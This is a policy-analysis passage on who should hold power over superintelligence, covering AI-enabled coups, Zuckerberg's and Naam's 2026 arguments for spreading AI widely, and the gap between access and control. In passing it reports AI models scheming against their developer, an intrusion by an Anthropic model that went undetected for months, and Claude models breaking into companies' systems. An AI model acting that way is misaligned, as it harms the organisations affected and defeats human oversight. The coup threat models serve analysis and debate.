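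A larger group can also pay for things that everyone values a little. Suppose each person values some shared good, such as preventing suffering far away, at a thousandth of what they would most like to buy for themselves. A deal in which everybody contributes is worthwhile for each of them if at least 1,000 people take part. A third benefit is that people reflect better among equals who disagree with them. Most of this gain comes from increasing the group from one person to between ten and a hundred, so Herd's solitary ruler would miss it.

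Forethought warns that the results depend heavily on guesses. Its estimate of the share of people who would pursue the best use of resources ranges from one in four to one in a million. The model also assumes that there is one correct morality, under which twice the resources do twice as much good. It leaves out fairness and the fact that people who seize power tend to be worse than average. The author suspects that the best number of holders is higher than the models suggest.

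These results support including many people in decisions, but that doesn't require giving each person a separate superintelligence. A hundred thousand people could vote on the instructions for one shared system. That would bring in their different values without giving each of them a chance to invent a weapon. The shared system would also be a singleton, so its safety would depend on nobody being able to take it over or ignore the vote.

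### AI-enabled coups

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power in which AI does work that used to need many willing people. The plotters might be the leaders of an AI company, part of a government, or both together. Forethought concludes that preventing coups by small groups matters more than preventing slower kinds of concentration, such as growing inequality of wealth. A coup could leave power with ten people who know each other well and who would be far less varied than ten people chosen at random.

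AI makes coups easier mainly by reducing the number of people who have to agree. Suppose a takeover needs 1,000 soldiers, officials and engineers, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.004 per cent. If AI replaces all but ten of them, the chance rises to 90 per cent.

Dividing power between states or companies doesn't prevent coups, because each can suffer one, but it does limit the damage. If three holders, A, B and C, each have an independent 10 per cent chance of a coup, the chance of at least one is 27 per cent, but the chance of coups in all three is only 0.1 per cent. With a single holder, the chance is 10 per cent, and nobody outside could resist. Divided power therefore makes coups more frequent but a worldwide dictatorship less likely, unless the people who seize A use its lead against B and C.

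Outsiders could also steal a system. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies assume Chinese spies have probably already infiltrated their companies. If they are right, a government that tries to keep superintelligence in one trusted project may unknowingly share it with its main rival.

One commenter on the debate between Herd and cousin_it proposed keeping the present arrangement, in which companies sell wide access to powerful AI and restrict its most dangerous uses. But the commenter wanted to make it much harder for a company, a head of state or a group of hackers to take over the system, and to give the public more say in choosing the restrictions. The only way the commenter suggested to achieve this, half-jokingly, was to put the servers on the Moon.

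### What industry leaders said in 2026

The most prominent case for spreading superintelligence widely is *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He argues that no single system could be good to everyone, because people's values conflict and any system would have to favour some over others. He therefore wants safety to come from a balance of power between billions of people, each with a superintelligent agent that serves their own goals. He thinks the most dangerous scenario is one where a company trains a powerful model and keeps it for itself.

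Zuckerberg draws an analogy with lawyers. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases unfairly, but if everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Equally good lawyers produce justice because a court hears both sides and can enforce its decision, but rival states have no such court. His second example, computer security, is better. If everyone can use the best tool for finding flaws, owners can repair their systems before attackers exploit them, but this works only if owners make the repairs.

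Zuckerberg is less convincing about biology. He notes that few people have used the ability to make harmful compounds, and says companies should adjust if harmful examples begin to appear. This works for dangers that start small, but the adjustment would come too late if the first example were an engineered pandemic. He also suggests controlling the physical materials, which could help even after the knowledge has spread.

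The essay's proposal also has a serious problem. Zuckerberg accepts that a self-improving AI might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that companies give self-improving AI enough computing power to stay competitive while committing the large majority to people's own goals. But with a hundredfold gain, a system using 1 per cent of the world's computing power would already match the other 99 per cent. Committing most chips to people's goals would therefore guarantee them most of the intelligence only if their own agents got the same improvements almost at once.

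Platformer (2026) criticized Zuckerberg for treating safety as a question of who has power instead of whether anyone can control the systems, and pointed to recent revelations about OpenAI models scheming against the company. Zuckerberg does discuss control, but he expects adoption to ensure it. He argues that billions of people will use personal agents only if the agents serve them, so wide use would show that developers had solved alignment. In a post the following month, Zuckerberg (2026) added that companies also risk being liable for harm their models cause. These incentives are real, but they work best on faults that customers notice. Anthropic took more than six months to discover an intrusion by one of its own models, and ordinary users would have had little chance of detecting it.

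Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), and has a smaller commercial stake. Naam, a computer scientist, novelist and clean-energy investor who was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, regards concentrated power as the greatest risk. He thinks that competition between several companies with closed models is already much safer than a monopoly, that open-weight models add protection, and that developers should use each other's AIs to check their own.

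In a July post, Naam argued that the burden of proof is on those who say AI is too dangerous to spread. He wrote that plural societies have done best for their people and that over-concentrated power caused some of the last century's greatest catastrophes, while fears of runaway AI rest largely on thought experiments. A reader replied that variety isn't always good, and gave a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as an example.

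A better argument for putting the burden of proof where Naam does is that a divided world can still unite later, while a singleton may be impossible to undo. This favours keeping power divided while the evidence is unclear. The argument is weaker if dividing power risks extinction, which is also irreversible.

Naam also says he would change his mind if "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk." Few people in this debate name such a test. The cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems show that a model can do serious harm nobody intended, but they fall far short of his threshold. The test also doesn't cover Herd's main worry, that a person will order an obedient AI to build a weapon.

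The heads of the leading companies take a position between giving power to one ruler and giving it to everyone. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk all called for "pacing" AI development in September, and that Zuckerberg didn't join them. Altman and Brockman have since said that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but they also propose limits that every developer would share. Amodei wants American law to require outside testing and a speed limit on self-improvement. Their proposals would leave power with several supervised companies.

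Each of these positions suits the person who holds it. Fortune (2026) notes that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Open models and distillation, both of which Zuckerberg defends, let a company that is behind learn from the leaders. Such a company also gains if customers come to see the leaders as dangerous. PPC Land observed that his 6,500-word letter never mentions advertising, Meta's main business, which would benefit from an agent that knows everything its user cares about.

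AI company leaders also have an interest in shared limits, which could protect their position against newcomers, and large companies can meet costly safety rules more easily. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticised AI executives for suggesting that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep people safe from it. This is a reason to give little weight to a company leader's belief in the arguments, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

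### Access and control

Zuckerberg promises to give everyone superintelligence, but he mostly means access to it. He describes free agents for billions of people and an auction for extra computing power. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* objects that "access is not power", because a person whose agent comes from a giant platform doesn't control it. The difference between access and power lies in who can change the system and who can take it away.

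| What a person has | Who decides what the AI refuses | Who can cut the person off |
|---|---|---|
| An account with an AI company | The company and its government | The company and its government |
| Open weights on rented chips | Mostly the user | The owner of the chips and its government |
| Open weights on the user's own chips | The user | Nobody, without taking the chips |

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for all its customers to comply with a government order. The customers had access to Fable 5 but no control over it. If people relied on AI agents they did not control to check the power of companies and governments, those companies and governments could remove the check when it mattered most.

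Meta plans a fully private mode that would prevent even Meta from reading what people tell their agents. This would make it harder to spy on opponents, but it wouldn't stop the company from changing how the agents behave. Zuckerberg also says that nobody, including himself, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, and that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for each release. This would limit his power if the directors are willing to refuse him, but he controls the company, so he could presumably replace them.

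An auction would also divide access unequally. A company with 10,000 times a person's budget could buy roughly 10,000 times as much computing power, so its agents could outwork that person's agent in any dispute. Giving everyone the same model doesn't balance power if some can run thousands of copies of it.

Jeremy Daly calls the choice between a small elite and Meta a false one. Governments could also regulate high-risk uses, require independent audits, make companies liable for harm and pay for public research. These measures would let the public influence a system without giving everyone a copy.

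Open weights come closest to giving users real control, but they bring back the danger of proliferation. Herd said in the debate that developers don't seem on course to remove dangerous abilities from open models while keeping the useful ones. He added that companies can monitor closed models much more easily, but people couldn't use those models to resist whoever controls the companies, which he expects will probably be the government. Safeguards that stop a user from building a weapon can also stop that user from opposing a tyrant, because somebody else decides what the AI will do.
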